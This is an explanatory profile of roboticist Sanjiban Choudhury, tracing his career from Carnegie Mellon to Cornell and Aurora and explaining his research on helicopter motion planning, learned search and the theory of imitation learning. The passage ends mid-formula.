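# Sanjiban Choudhury: career, collaborators and research from Carnegie Mellon to Cornell

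## Career in outline and basic terms

Sanjiban Choudhury is a roboticist and an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. He leads a research group there called PoRTaL (People and Robots Teaching and Learning), and has also done machine-learning research for Aurora, a company that builds self-driving trucks. Much of his research is on how machines can learn to act well from someone or something that already knows how. He started with autonomous helicopters, moved on to self-driving vehicles, and now works on everyday robots and on language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

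Choudhury held his Cornell post in January 2026, when the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, announced an award to him, according to New India Abroad's *Cornell’s Sanjiban Choudhury wins NSF career award*. It is uncertain whether he still works for Aurora. On his homepage he calls himself "an Assistant Professor at Cornell CS and ML Researcher at Aurora", and that line was still up in November 2025, but the newest news item on the page was from February 2025.

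| When | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Degree years unknown; dissertation on robot soccer, 2011 | BTech and MTech | Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur |
| Doctoral thesis, February 2018 | MS and PhD | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2018–2019 | Postdoctoral fellow | University of Washington |
| Start year unknown; there by January 2022 | Machine-learning researcher | Aurora |
| Start year unconfirmed, probably 2022 | Assistant professor | Cornell University |

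Some of these dates are more certain than others. New India Abroad reports all four degrees but gives no years. The 2011 date comes from a dissertation, *Application of reinforcement learning in robot soccer*, listed under the name S. Choudhury in *Sanjiban Choudhury*, a profile on the grant-search site GrantForward. This is weak evidence, because the site compiles its publication lists automatically and this one also includes a 1985 paper on a heart drug and a 1989 paper on the rocks of South Rajasthan, which are plainly other people's. Still, the dissertation is probably his, since it comes from the right institute and the right field.

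In publication lists, initials are not enough to distinguish Sanjiban Choudhury's work from that of Shushman Choudhury, who took a master's degree in 2017 in the laboratory that Sanjiban joined as a postdoc. One 2017 paper on robot planning has two authors who both appear as "S Choudhury".

Choudhury wrote his doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Motion Planning*, at Carnegie Mellon. It is about motion planners, the programs that search for a path a robot can follow without collision. He had probably arrived by 2012, the year of the earliest report from the university's Robotics Institute on GrantForward's list. The Personal Robotics Lab at the University of Washington, which the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa founded, lists him as a postdoctoral fellow for 2018–2019 and as the instructor of a course on mobile robots in spring 2019.

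No reliable public page gives the year Choudhury started at Aurora or at Cornell. The earliest dated evidence of either job is a talk he gave at Stanford on 21 January 2022. The seminar archive on Stanford ASL's *Schedule Fall 2025* lists his affiliation for that talk as "Cornell University (currently at Aurora)", which suggests that he had accepted the Cornell job but not yet started it. Class Central's *Interactive Imitation Learning*, an undated listing of a talk at the University of Washington, also describes him as a research scientist at Aurora and an "incoming" assistant professor at Cornell. The only exact start date, 1 August 2022 for Cornell, comes from ScholarLink's *Dr. Sanjiban Choudhury*, an unofficial profile. The date is plausible, but no Cornell page confirms it.

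### The basic terms, through one example

Both talks were titled *Interactive Imitation Learning: Planning Alongside Humans*. Most of Choudhury's later work builds on interactive imitation learning, which can be explained with the example of a car learning to keep its lane.

Someone drives a car for several hours while a camera records the road ahead and a sensor records the angle of the steering wheel. An engineer wants to use these recordings to produce a *policy*, a rule that maps what the car observes to its next action. These days the policy is usually a neural network. The driver is the *expert*, whose behaviour the policy should match.

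*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. These agents, or experts, can be humans or computer programs. Imitating a program is useful because an algorithm that finds excellent answers is often too slow, or needs too much memory, to run on a moving vehicle, while a network trained to give much the same answers can respond immediately.

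The simplest way to get the policy is *behaviour cloning*. The engineer splits the recordings into pairs of a camera image and the steering angle at that moment, then adjusts the network until it predicts the angle from the image. Technically, this is the same task as teaching a network to label photographs. The car doesn't have to drive during training, so the method is cheap and safe.

Behaviour cloning needs the steering angles. Dashcam footage from the internet would show how the car moved but not how the driver turned the wheel, so the learner would have to work out the missing actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this harder case implicit imitation. A robot that learns a kitchen task from a video of a person has a similar problem, made harder because its arm is not built like the person's.

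Even with perfect recordings, the network can run into trouble when it drives the car. If it steers slightly too far to the right on a bend, the car might end up half a metre nearer the edge than the driver kept it, where the camera shows a view that rarely appears in the recordings. The network's predictions are less reliable for unfamiliar views, so its next error is likely to be larger and to move the car into an even less familiar position. Within seconds the car may be off the road. The driver's skill contributes to the problem, because a driver who never drifts records no examples of how to recover.

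Statisticians use *covariate shift* for any change in the inputs between training and use, such as a new town or a snowy day. A learner can also cause this change itself, when its actions lead it into situations that differ from those in its training data. In the abstract of his 2022 talk at Stanford ASL, Choudhury called this "feedback-driven covariate shift" and treated it as a recurring problem in learning from people.

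Errors can multiply quickly when one leads to another. Suppose a driving policy makes one wrong decision in a thousand on familiar views. If errors did not affect later decisions, the policy would average 0.1 errors on a stretch of road that needs a hundred decisions. If the car is instead lost after the first error and every later decision is wrong too, the average rises to about five. On a stretch twice as long it is about nineteen, so doubling the distance nearly quadruples the errors.

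That is a worst case, and many real tasks are less difficult. A cloned policy can drive well if a slip barely changes the next camera images, or if the recordings include wobbles and recoveries. But it is hard to tell in advance whether it will. Recordings held back from training show the expert's situations again, where the network does well, so its test score will be much the same whether the car would stay on the road or leave it. For the same reason, recording more hours of careful driving helps less than one might hope.

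*Interactive imitation learning* goes after the cause. The learner acts during training, and the expert gives feedback on the situations it reaches. The standard algorithm is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. Bagnell now works at Aurora and shares many papers and patents with Choudhury on GrantForward's list. For the lane-keeping car the procedure runs like this:

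1. Train a first policy on the recorded driving, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. Let that policy steer, in a simulator or on a closed track, and record the views it meets, including the bad ones near the edge.
3. Ask the expert which steering angle each of those views calls for.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, retrain on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the collection contains examples of the car drifting towards the edge, paired with the steering that corrects it. The old examples stay in because a network trained only on the latest corrections could get worse at ordinary driving. In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions while the car is moving, so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time off the road. Under suitable conditions, errors then grow roughly in proportion to the length of the drive, without the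 near-quadrupling of the earlier example. The network must be able to fit the combined data, and the expert must be able to recover easily from a slip, because corrections cannot help after an unrecoverable mistake.

DAgger is also hard on the expert, who has to be available for round after round. Naming the right steering angle for a picture is odd for someone who normally steers by feel. These problems mostly disappear when the expert is a computer program.

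In all the methods above, the learner copies actions. The remaining terms concern methods that use a *reward*, a score for how well the learner is doing.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. For the car, an engineer might define the reward as a score that rises while the car is centred in its lane and falls when it touches a line. This training needs no expert, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis estimate that it often takes thousands or millions of steps.

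*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward from the expert's behaviour. The engineer looks for a reward function that scores the recorded driving highly, then trains a policy to score highly on it too. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, says Aurora uses IRL to learn a reward that makes the demonstrated human driving the most probable.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns a reward from people's judgements. For example, a person picks the better of two drives, the reward is fitted to many such choices, and the policy trains on that reward. The method is best known from language models, but Bagnell says the first work on learning a reward from preferences and planning with it was on machines choosing routes across terrain.

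The advantage of inferring a reward is clearest when conditions change. If a car is towing a heavy trailer, the recorded steering angles may be wrong, but staying in the middle of the lane is still the right goal. A policy retrained on the inferred reward can adapt, and may even drive better than the person who supplied the recordings, whereas a cloned policy has no reward to optimize. The policy in IRL also usually practises during training, so it is exposed to the results of its own mistakes before anyone puts it on a road.

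However, the recordings rarely identify the reward uniquely. A driver who always keeps to the centre might care about the centre, distance from the kerb, or both, and the difference shows only when the lane narrows. Preferences can help with situations missing from the recordings. Bagnell explains that Aurora has people label virtual tests where human driving is unavailable or not informative enough. IRL in its usual form also takes a lot of computation, because every new guess at the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning to find out how a policy would behave under it.

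## Motion planning at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington

Much of Choudhury's doctoral research was about getting a full-size helicopter to fly itself safely. He worked on this with Sebastian Scherer, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and Sankalp Arora, then a master's student there. They used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which Scherer already knew from earlier research. *Self-Aware Helicopters* (Chamberlain, Scherer and Singh, 2011) had described it flying through unmapped terrain, finding a landing site and landing with no human input. The US Office of Naval Research funded the later project, which was for carrying cargo.

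### Why one planner was not enough

The helicopter flew low, at up to 56 metres per second (about 200 km/h), over ground it had no map of. Its laser scanner detected hills and trees only when they came within range. In one simulation the range was 150 metres and the helicopter flew at 25 metres per second, so an obstacle straight ahead was six seconds away when first detected. In that time the system had to find a way around it within the helicopter's limits on banking, climbing and braking.

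Motion planners use different methods, which fail in different situations. An *optimizer* starts with a rough path and gradually bends it away from obstacles. The result is smooth and fast when small adjustments are enough. But if the rough path runs through the middle of a building, adjustments in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the path stuck there. A *sampling planner* connects randomly chosen points into a growing tree of possible paths. It gets around buildings well, but its routes wobble and its performance is hard to predict. *Graph search* systematically searches a network of short, predefined motions. It can guarantee the best path in the network, but the version the team tried was too slow, and they stopped developing it.

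In *The Planner Ensemble and Trajectory Executive* (2014), Choudhury, Arora and Scherer found that the best choice of planner depended heavily on the terrain. In a simulated Grand Canyon, the optimizer supplied the chosen path 66% of the time and the sampling planner 34%. In a simulated San Diego, the optimizer's share was 29% and the sampling planner's was 71%.

### Several planners and one safety check

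Their answer was to run several planners at once and leave the final decision to a much simpler program, the *trajectory executive*. The system works like this:

1. Every planner works on the same problem and submits a path whenever it has one.
2. A filter simulates a helicopter trying to follow each path, and passes on the path that the simulated helicopter actually flew.
3. The executive, which runs about ten times a second, collects the new paths and a few it kept from the previous cycle. It adjusts the old ones so that they start from where the helicopter will shortly be.
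4. It throws out any path that would leave the helicopter without an emergency manoeuvre.
5. It sends the cheapest remaining path to the flight controls. Cost depends mainly on flight time and closeness to obstacles.
6. It keeps a few other good paths that run through different airspace, in case a new obstacle blocks the chosen one.

The fourth step keeps the helicopter safe. Before the helicopter moves on, the executive checks that at least one manoeuvre in its emergency library would still work from the next position. The whole manoeuvre has to fit inside space that the scanner has already found to be empty, so unseen space counts as blocked. If no manoeuvre passes, the helicopter immediately flies one that passed the previous check, so a helicopter that starts with a safe manoeuvre available always has one. A companion paper, *A Principled Approach to Enable Safe and High Performance Maneuvers*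 (Arora, Choudhury and colleagues, 2014), covers this safety method.

With this arrangement the planners can be complicated, slow or occasionally wrong, because only the executive has to be right every time, and it is small enough to check thoroughly. Choudhury, Arora and Scherer gave the executive fixed limits on memory and running time so that it could be certified under DO-178B, a standard for aviation software, but they do not report that it has been certified.

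They compared the full system with a single planner in two simulated obstacle courses, running 100 trials on each. The single planner succeeded in 83% of trials on the course with two poles and 5% on the course with four walls and only one opening. The full system succeeded in every trial on both. However, the single planner flew without the executive's safety checks or its stock of spare paths, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having more planners.

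The spare paths mattered in real flights. During landings at Quantico, Virginia, a tree hidden from the scanner appeared late in the approach, and the executive switched to a spare path before the optimizer could react. The helicopter never needed a path from the sampling planner in eight flights there, but it did at Mesa, Arizona, where one route ran between a mountain and a no-fly zone. The optimizer got stuck because the mountain pushed its path into the no-fly zone, while the sampling planner found a safe path. The helicopter passed the mountain at 30 metres per second, below the headline speed of 56.

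### Choosing planners that fail on different problems

An ensemble of planners is useful only if its members fail on different problems. In a hypothetical set of 100 planning problems, planner A solves 70, B solves 65 and C solves 40. C solves 25 of the 30 problems that A fails on, while B solves only 5 of them. A and C together therefore solve 95 problems, compared with 75 for A and B, even though C solves fewer than B on its own.

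Choudhury, Arora and Scherer (2015), in *The Planner Ensemble*, automated this kind of choice for a library of 20 planners. They scored each planner on the quality of its paths, with zero if it found none, and gave an ensemble the score of its best member on each problem. The procedure starts with the planner that has the best average score, then adds whichever planner raises the combined score the most. In the invented example it would pick A and then C. Always taking the biggest gain is guaranteed to reach at least about 63% of the best possible score, because a planner never adds more to a larger ensemble than to a smaller one.

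Running all 20 planners on every problem would take too long, so a model first uses the layout of the obstacles to predict how well each one will do. The procedure runs only the planner with the highest predicted gain. If its actual result still beats the predictions for the others, it joins the ensemble.

In a simulated forest with a complete map, the model predicted a score of 0.99 for an optimizer called CHOMP, but it scored 0.68. The method instead gave first place to a sampling planner that searches only near the direct route, which scored 0.85 alone and 0.92 with CHOMP added. So the method can correct a prediction that is too high. A prediction that is too low is a bigger problem, because the procedure may never run that planner and reveal the error. The 63% guarantee also applies to real gains, which the predictions only approximate.

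In a simulated city, the best pair included a graph search when the map was complete. With an incomplete map, the procedure selected the same pair as in the forest, because the problem looks easier when the helicopter sees only the front row of buildings.

Choudhury and colleagues also identified a difficulty much like covariate shift. The chosen planners determine where the helicopter flies and therefore which problems it meets next, which may not resemble the problems used to choose the planners. They cited the paper that introduced DAgger as a possible approach.

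### What the flight hours can show

Choudhury, Dugar and colleagues (2019) reported the most extensive flight tests in *High performance and safe flight of full-scale helicopters from takeoff to landing*, with more than 109 hours of autonomous flight and 590 hours with a pilot in the loop, on three helicopters. By then the system had three layers. One planned the whole route, another planned the next stretch in more detail, and the safety executive checked the result. The system also used past data to choose a list of planners suited to the situation.

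This is strong evidence that the design works in real wind with real sensors, but much weaker evidence about rare accidents. Even if nothing had gone wrong in 109 autonomous hours, the usual statistical calculation could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates worse than about one every 36 hours. The 590 hours add less evidence than the same number of hours without a pilot would, since a pilot can step in before a planning mistake causes an accident.

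The safety guarantee also holds only if the scanner detects the obstacle, the flight controls follow the chosen path, and space that was empty a moment ago stays empty. More flight hours cannot remove these conditions, and another aircraft could break the last one by entering that space.

### The thesis: from choosing planners to changing the search

*Adaptive Motion Planning* built on the ensemble in three parts, each of which adapts more closely to the problem at hand:

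- **A fixed mix of problems.** The robot uses one diverse ensemble, chosen in advance.
- **A changing mix.** A program picks a new ensemble for each situation. Choudhury trained a list of predictors for this, with each one concentrating on cases where the earlier choices had failed. Where there was no training data, he borrowed algorithms from *online paging*, the problem of deciding what a computer should keep in its small, fast memory.
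- **A search that adapts as it goes.** Instead of choosing among finished planners, the robot changes how a single planner searches while the search is still running.

The last part of the thesis dealt with a weakness of the ensemble, that planners running side by side repeat much of each other's work. Choudhury tested the thesis's methods on the full-size helicopter, a large six-rotor drone and a small quadrotor.

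### A teacher that sees the whole map

One of the adaptive methods treated planning as an imitation learning problem. *Learning Heuristic Search via Imitation* (2017) introduced the version for path search, and Choudhury, Bhardwaj and colleagues described the method in full in *Data-driven Planning via Imitation Learning* (2017).

A path planner searches outwards from the start. At each step it picks one point on the edge of the explored area and *expands* it, checking where the robot could go from there without a collision. These checks take most of the time, so a good planner expands as few points as possible. A common rule is to expand whichever point is closest to the goal in a straight line. That works in open space but does badly in a "bug trap", a pocket of obstacles that opens away from the goal, because the search fills the whole pocket before leaving it.

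Someone looking at the complete map would see the trap at once. The robot has no such view, but during training a teacher can. The learner is a policy that sees only what the search has uncovered so far. Training goes as follows:

1. Pick a training map, a start and a goal. The teacher works backwards from the goal and calculates how many steps away every point on the map is.
2. Run a search in which the teacher makes some of the choices and the learner makes the rest. The learner's share grows from round to round.
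3. At random moments, pick a point the search could expand next. Record what the search knows about it, along with the teacher's figure for its distance from the goal.
4. Add these records to all the earlier ones, retrain the learner to predict the teacher's figures, and repeat. At the end, keep the version that did best on a separate set of maps.

This is close to DAgger, except that the learner predicts costs instead of copying actions.

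It may seem unfair to ask a learner to match a teacher that knows more. But suppose two equally likely maps look identical so far, and a certain point is 10 steps from the goal on one and 50 on the other. The learner cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction is the average, 30. In general, if *h* is everything the search has found so far, *m* is the full map and *v* is a candidate point, the ideal learner predicts

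predicted cost(*h*, *v*) = E[ teacher's cost(*m*, *v*) | *h* ]

where E stands for the average over all maps that fit *h*, weighted by how likely they are. Choudhury and colleagues prove that imitating the map-seeing teacher is equivalent to imitating an imaginary one that knows only *h* and calculates this average. The learner gets the benefit of the average without ever having to list the possible maps.

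The learned searches reflected the maps they were trained on. When the training maps had a wall with a gap that could be anywhere, the search went to the middle of the wall and then along it. When the gap was at the bottom in 70% of maps and at the top in the rest, the search tried the bottom first.

The main test used eight kinds of map, all on grids of 200 by 200 points. Each kind had 200 maps for training, 70 for choosing the best version and 100 for the final test. The scores below measure how many points the search expanded, so lower is better. A score of 0 corresponds to 200 expansions and 1 to 5,000.

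| Kind of map | Learner trained as above | Learner trained only on the teacher's own searches | Straight-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating gaps | 0.039 | 0.432 | 1.000 |
| Gaps and forest | 0.221 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mazes | 0.103 | 0.238 | 0.185 |
| Forest | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Single bug trap | 0.158 | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Several bug traps | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.648 |

The middle column is close to behaviour cloning. Its learner was trained only on the situations that a perfect searcher gets into, and it did far worse on maps with gaps, which is good evidence for letting the learner make its own mistakes during training. The new method beat seven alternatives on seven of the eight kinds of map. The exception was maps with a single bug trap, where a trial-and-error method scored 0.057. Some of the wins were tiny, and the result on maps with several bug traps was effectively a tie.

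The method also did well on problems taken from real aircraft. In a simulated canyon, the learned search found a path for the helicopter after 18 expansions, in 100 milliseconds, while A* needed 2,531 expansions and 7,000 milliseconds. The 70-fold speedup claimed in the paper comes from this one canyon, and A* was looking for the shortest path while the learned search was looking for any path. A fairer comparison is with a greedy search that also accepts any path, which needed 142 expansions and 500 milliseconds, so the learned search was about five times faster. In a maze of no-fly zones for a quadrotor, the figures were 180 expansions against 661. The team then ran the learned search on board a real quadrotor, which kept finding new paths as it flew through a similar maze.

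The biggest limitation is that a learner trained this way has no reason to look for information its teacher already has. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the door in a dark room. The robot should turn on the light first, but the teacher already knows where the door is and never touches the switch, so the robot learns to grope around in the dark.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in path search, because expanding a promising point also reveals something about the map. A robot that has to decide whether to stop and look around would face it. Working backwards from the goal to every point also becomes infeasible when the robot has many joints or other moving parts to plan for. A teacher of this kind is called a *privileged teacher*, and Choudhury later returned to the idea with language models.

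### Lazy search

As a postdoc, Choudhury worked with Siddhartha Srinivasa, who had moved to Seattle in 2017 after 18 years at Carnegie Mellon. One line of research in Srinivasa's laboratory, *lazy search*, addressed the same time-consuming collision checks without training data.

A lazy planner represents possible motions as a network of points joined by *edges*. It assumes every edge is free of obstacles until a check shows otherwise. It finds the shortest path on that assumption, checks edges along it, and searches again if one is blocked. The planner can stop when every edge on the current shortest path has passed, because any other route would be at least as long even if all its unchecked edges were free. This avoids checking edges that never appear on a candidate shortest path.

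The difficulty is deciding when to check edges for collisions. If a planner completes a ten-edge route before checking any of it, and the third edge runs through a wall, its work on the last seven is wasted. But checking every edge as soon as the planner reaches it wastes collision checks on routes it will soon abandon.

*Generalized Lazy Search for Robot Motion Planning* (2019) separates the choice of when to pause the search from the choice of which edge to check during the pause. An *event* triggers the pause, such as reaching the goal or reaching a point that looks closer to the goal than anything checked so far. A *selector* then picks the edge. One selector alternates between the unchecked edge nearest the start and the one nearest the goal. Several earlier lazy algorithms are particular combinations of an event and a selector. A designer can also try new combinations, provided that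 each pause leads to at least one new check.

### Learning from when a person takes over

Choudhury's other line of research returned to human teachers, for whom DAgger's constant labelling is a burden. It is more natural for them to watch the robot and grab the controls when something goes wrong, as a driving instructor does. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) worked out how a robot can learn both from these interventions and from the times when the person does nothing.

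Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, assigns a cost to every action the robot could take in a given situation, and the robot always picks the cheapest. Each drive then supplies three kinds of lesson:

- While the person lets the robot drive, its actions are good enough, so their cost should be below a fixed threshold.
- The robot's last few actions before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above the threshold. In the experiments this covered the last 15 steps, or about three metres.
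- While the person is driving, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

After each round, the method adds the new rules to the old ones and adjusts the costs to break as few of them as possible, with larger penalties for larger violations. The robot has to drive well enough that the person doesn't intervene, but it doesn't have to copy the person exactly.

Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They compared it with behaviour cloning and with HG-DAgger, an earlier method that learns only from the person's actions after a takeover. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

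| Driver | Samples from the person | Total samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | more than 1,680, without success | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

In simulation the new method needed the least data. On the real car it needed about 40% more data from the person than HG-DAgger, though this was still only about a minute of driving, and it drove much more smoothly. HG-DAgger weaved from side to side because its training data consisted largely of emergency swerves, while the new method also learned from ordinary driving that the person had chosen not to correct.

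How strict the expert is also matters. In simulations where a program played the expert, a very strict expert took over so often that the learner rarely got into trouble and had little chance to learn from it, while a very relaxed one gave hardly any feedback. Real people are also less consistent than a program, and the method relies on exactly when they take over. If a supervisor looks away for a few seconds, the learner treats everything it does in that time as approved. Spencer and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on an alert and consistent expert, and planned a user study to find out how well it works without one.

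## Self-driving research at Aurora and the theory of imitation learning

Choudhury was working for Aurora Innovation by February 2021, nearly a year before his talk at Stanford. *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, a paper from that month, lists him at the company and gives his Aurora email address (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021). Fortune (2017) reported that Chris Urmson, Sterling Anderson and Drew Bagnell, who had worked on self-driving vehicles at Google, Tesla and Uber, had launched the company. Choudhury's helicopter research makes it easy to confuse Aurora Innovation with Aurora Flight Sciences, a different company that makes aircraft.

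Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists Choudhury as an inventor on five patents held by Aurora Operations. Of the four most recent, two are about controlling autonomous vehicles (April 2024 and June 2025), one is about training machine-learning models in simulation (May 2024), and one is about validating autonomous vehicles (September 2024). Bagnell and Arun Venkatraman, another Aurora researcher, are co-inventors on all four. Patents often take years to be granted, so the dates do not show when he did the work, and the patents do not show whether Aurora's trucks use it.

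His published research from this period is mostly theory. He did much of it with Bagnell and two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Gokul Swamy and Steven Wu. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) still listed him at both Cornell and Aurora in March 2025.

### Policies that copy their own last action

The February 2021 paper is about a problem that several self-driving teams had run into. A driver approaching a yellow light may watch the light and the pedestrians, but the driver's foot usually stays on the same pedal from one moment to the next, so the previous action is an excellent predictor of the next one. If the driver changes pedals ten times in a recording of 1,000 decisions, a policy that repeats the last action gets 99% of them right.

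On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own. A policy that always repeated it would never change pedals. One that relies on it heavily may brake once by mistake and then keep braking, because each press of the brake makes the next more likely. This *latching effect* doesn't show up in tests on recordings, where the previous action always came from the driver.

Hiding past actions from the policy does not fully solve the problem, because the car's speed reveals much of the same information and a policy often needs its last action as an input to drive smoothly.

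Other researchers had blamed the problem on causal confusion, in which the policy treats a by-product of the driver's decision as its cause. Spencer and colleagues argued that the problem is ordinary covariate shift. In the experiments at issue, the learner had access to everything that influenced the expert, so cloning would have learned the right rule with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy. They accepted that if some influences were hidden, cloning could fail however much data it had.

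### Three regimes of difficulty

How much these errors cost depends on the length of the drive. Let *T* be the number of decisions, each costing between 0 and 1, and let *ε* be the policy's error rate. There are two bounds on how much more the policy can cost than the expert:

- **Quadratic, *εT*².** This applies to behaviour cloning, where *ε* is the error rate on the expert's recordings.
- **Linear, *uεT*.** This applies to DAgger, where *ε* is the error rate in situations the learner gets itself into. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

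With an error rate of 0.01, 100 decisions and *u* equal to 1, the linear bound is 1 and the quadratic bound is 100. The quadratic bound guarantees nothing here, because the total cost of 100 decisions cannot exceed 100 anyway. For that bound to fall to 1, the policy could make only one error in 10,000 decisions.

These are worst cases, and cloning often does much better. Spencer and colleagues explained the difference by dividing imitation problems into three regimes:

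| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit the situations the learner gets into? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Behaviour cloning with plenty of data |
| Middle ("Goldilocks") | No | Yes, at least occasionally | Recordings and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Not always | An expert who can answer questions during training |

In the easy regime, enough data can push the error rate towards zero, and then the length of the drive hardly matters. The learner in the hard regime can end up in situations the expert never encountered, so the recordings contain no examples of how to recover.

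The middle regime depends on *C*, the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any situation. Cloning's bound there is the smaller of *CuεT* and *εT*². If *C* is 20 in the example above, the bound is 20, much better than 100 but still 20 times the linear bound.

Spencer and colleagues proposed a family of methods called ALICE to close that gap without asking the expert anything more. The simplest version works like this:

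1. Run the current policy in a simulator to find out which situations it gets into.
2. Estimate how much more often it visits each kind of situation than the expert did.
3. Give the expert's recordings more weight where the learner goes more often. If the learner is near the edge of the lane ten times as often as the expert, recordings from there count ten times as much.
4. Retrain the policy and repeat.

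If the estimated ratios are accurate, the bound becomes linear again. But the experiments could not show whether this helps in practice, because plain cloning already did well on the standard tests. With 25 expert runs, it scored 500 out of 500 at balancing a pole, and on a simulated running robot it scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487. It did worst on a four-legged robot, scoring 3,353 against 4,186, with large variation between runs. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the standard tests were too easy and asked for better ones. They suspected, but did not show, that many real problems belong in the middle regime.

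### Imitation as a game

A month later, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, presented a broader theory that treats imitation as a game between two programs, the policy and a *critic*. The critic looks for a measurement, such as speed or distance from the centre of the lane, whose average differs between the policy's drives and the expert's. The policy changes to reduce the difference, then the critic looks for another one, and the process repeats. Such an average is called a *moment*, so this approach is called *moment matching*.

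If *J*(*π*, *f*) is the total of measurement *f* over a drive by policy *π*, the policy tries to make this as small as possible:

max over *f* of [ *J*(expert, *f*) − *J*(*π*, *f*) ]

When even the critic's best choice of *f* shows no difference, the policy does as well as the expert on every reward the critic could have chosen. The true reward doesn't need to be known, as long as it is one of these. The guarantee fails if the driver also cares about the passengers' comfort and none of the critic's measurements reflects it.

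The guarantee also depends on the feedback available during training. In the table, *ε* is the average difference per step that the critic can still find, and *H* is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from a mistake. The figures leave out constant factors.

| Feedback available | Typical method | Bound | With *ε* = 0.01, *T* = 100, *H* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings and practice runs | Inverse reinforcement learning | *εT* | 1 |
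| Recordings only | Behaviour cloning | *εT*² | 100 |
| Practice runs and an expert to ask | DAgger | *εHT* | 5 |

A robot walking along a clifftop shows why practice runs make such a difference. Suppose the robot has to walk for 100 steps, and its policy steps off the edge at the very start in 10% of runs. The expert's recordings all take place at the top, so a critic that uses only them measures a 10% chance of error on one step out of 100, an average of 0.001 per step. With practice runs, the critic's measurement also includes the steps the robot spends at the bottom, and the average rises to about 0.1. The robot actually spends an average of about 10 steps per run at the bottom, which matches *εT*² with the first critic's error as *ε* and *εT* with the second's.

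Practice runs do not make the cliff any less dangerous, though. To get the difference down to 0.01, the robot can fall in only about 1% of runs, so over 100 steps it can make only about one bad decision in 10,000. No form of feedback removes this difficulty when a mistake is permanent.

The team built a new algorithm for each kind of feedback. The clearest demonstration was a toy problem in which a drone flies through a forest. The expert sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right, so a learner that averages these actions flies straight into the tree. DAgger's corrections did not help because the learner still matched the average action. The new algorithm used measurements that rewarded swerving in either direction, and its drone got through. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) later adapted moment matching to address the latching effect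 when the learner cannot see something that affects the expert's choices.

### Starting from the expert's states

Inverse reinforcement learning has the tightest bound in the table, but it searches repeatedly for a good policy, and each search can be enormous. Three possible actions at each of 20 steps make about 3.5 billion sequences, and in the worst case only one earns the reward.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) reduced the search by starting the learner from states the expert visited in the recordings, rather than always from the beginning. One version works backwards from the end of the task. It starts the learner one step from the end to train the last decision, then one step earlier to train the decision before that, and so on. In the example, this leaves three options at each of 20 steps, or 60 in all. More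 generally, the practice needed in each round grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas the usual method can need exponentially more.

However, the quadratic bound returns, because the learner practises in places the expert reached, and it may not be able to reach them by itself. It still has an advantage over cloning because it learns from practice what its own later mistakes will lead to. Suppose a robot has to stay in the top two of three rows. The expert always stays in the middle row, but the robot tends to slip down a row at the second step. If the robot clones the expert, a slip takes it into the bottom row, whereas if it practises the rest of the run, it learns to move up first.

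Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some training runs from the expert's states and others from the usual starting points. It learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning on four of five simulated tasks. An even mix worked best for walking robots, while starting every run from an expert state worked best in mazes, where the hard part is finding the way. Despite the paper's title, FILTER still uses reinforcement learning, but it searches much less.

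The comparison with behaviour cloning (BC) is less informative because the team made the walking tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. Without this change, cloning would have matched the expert. The random actions resemble slips by real robots, but in 2021 Choudhury and his co-authors had warned against "contriving ways to handicap BC". FILTER also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and a car on a real road cannot be reset that way.

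### When cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can handle long tasks under certain conditions, contrary to what all this work assumes. The policy must be trained with *logarithmic loss*, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Language models already learn to predict text this way. The learner must also be able to represent the expert exactly and use the same policy at every step, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

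Their proof measures error per drive instead of per decision. Until they first disagree, the learner and the expert face the same situations. So if the learner would disagree with the expert at least once in 2% of the expert's drives, it will also disagree in 2% of its own. It can lose at most the full reward on each of those drives, or 2% of the maximum overall, however long the drives are.

With *n* recorded drives, a maximum total reward of *R* and a choice of *N* possible policies, the expected loss is, with probability 1 − *δ*, at most

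8*R* · ln(2*N*/*δ*) / *n*

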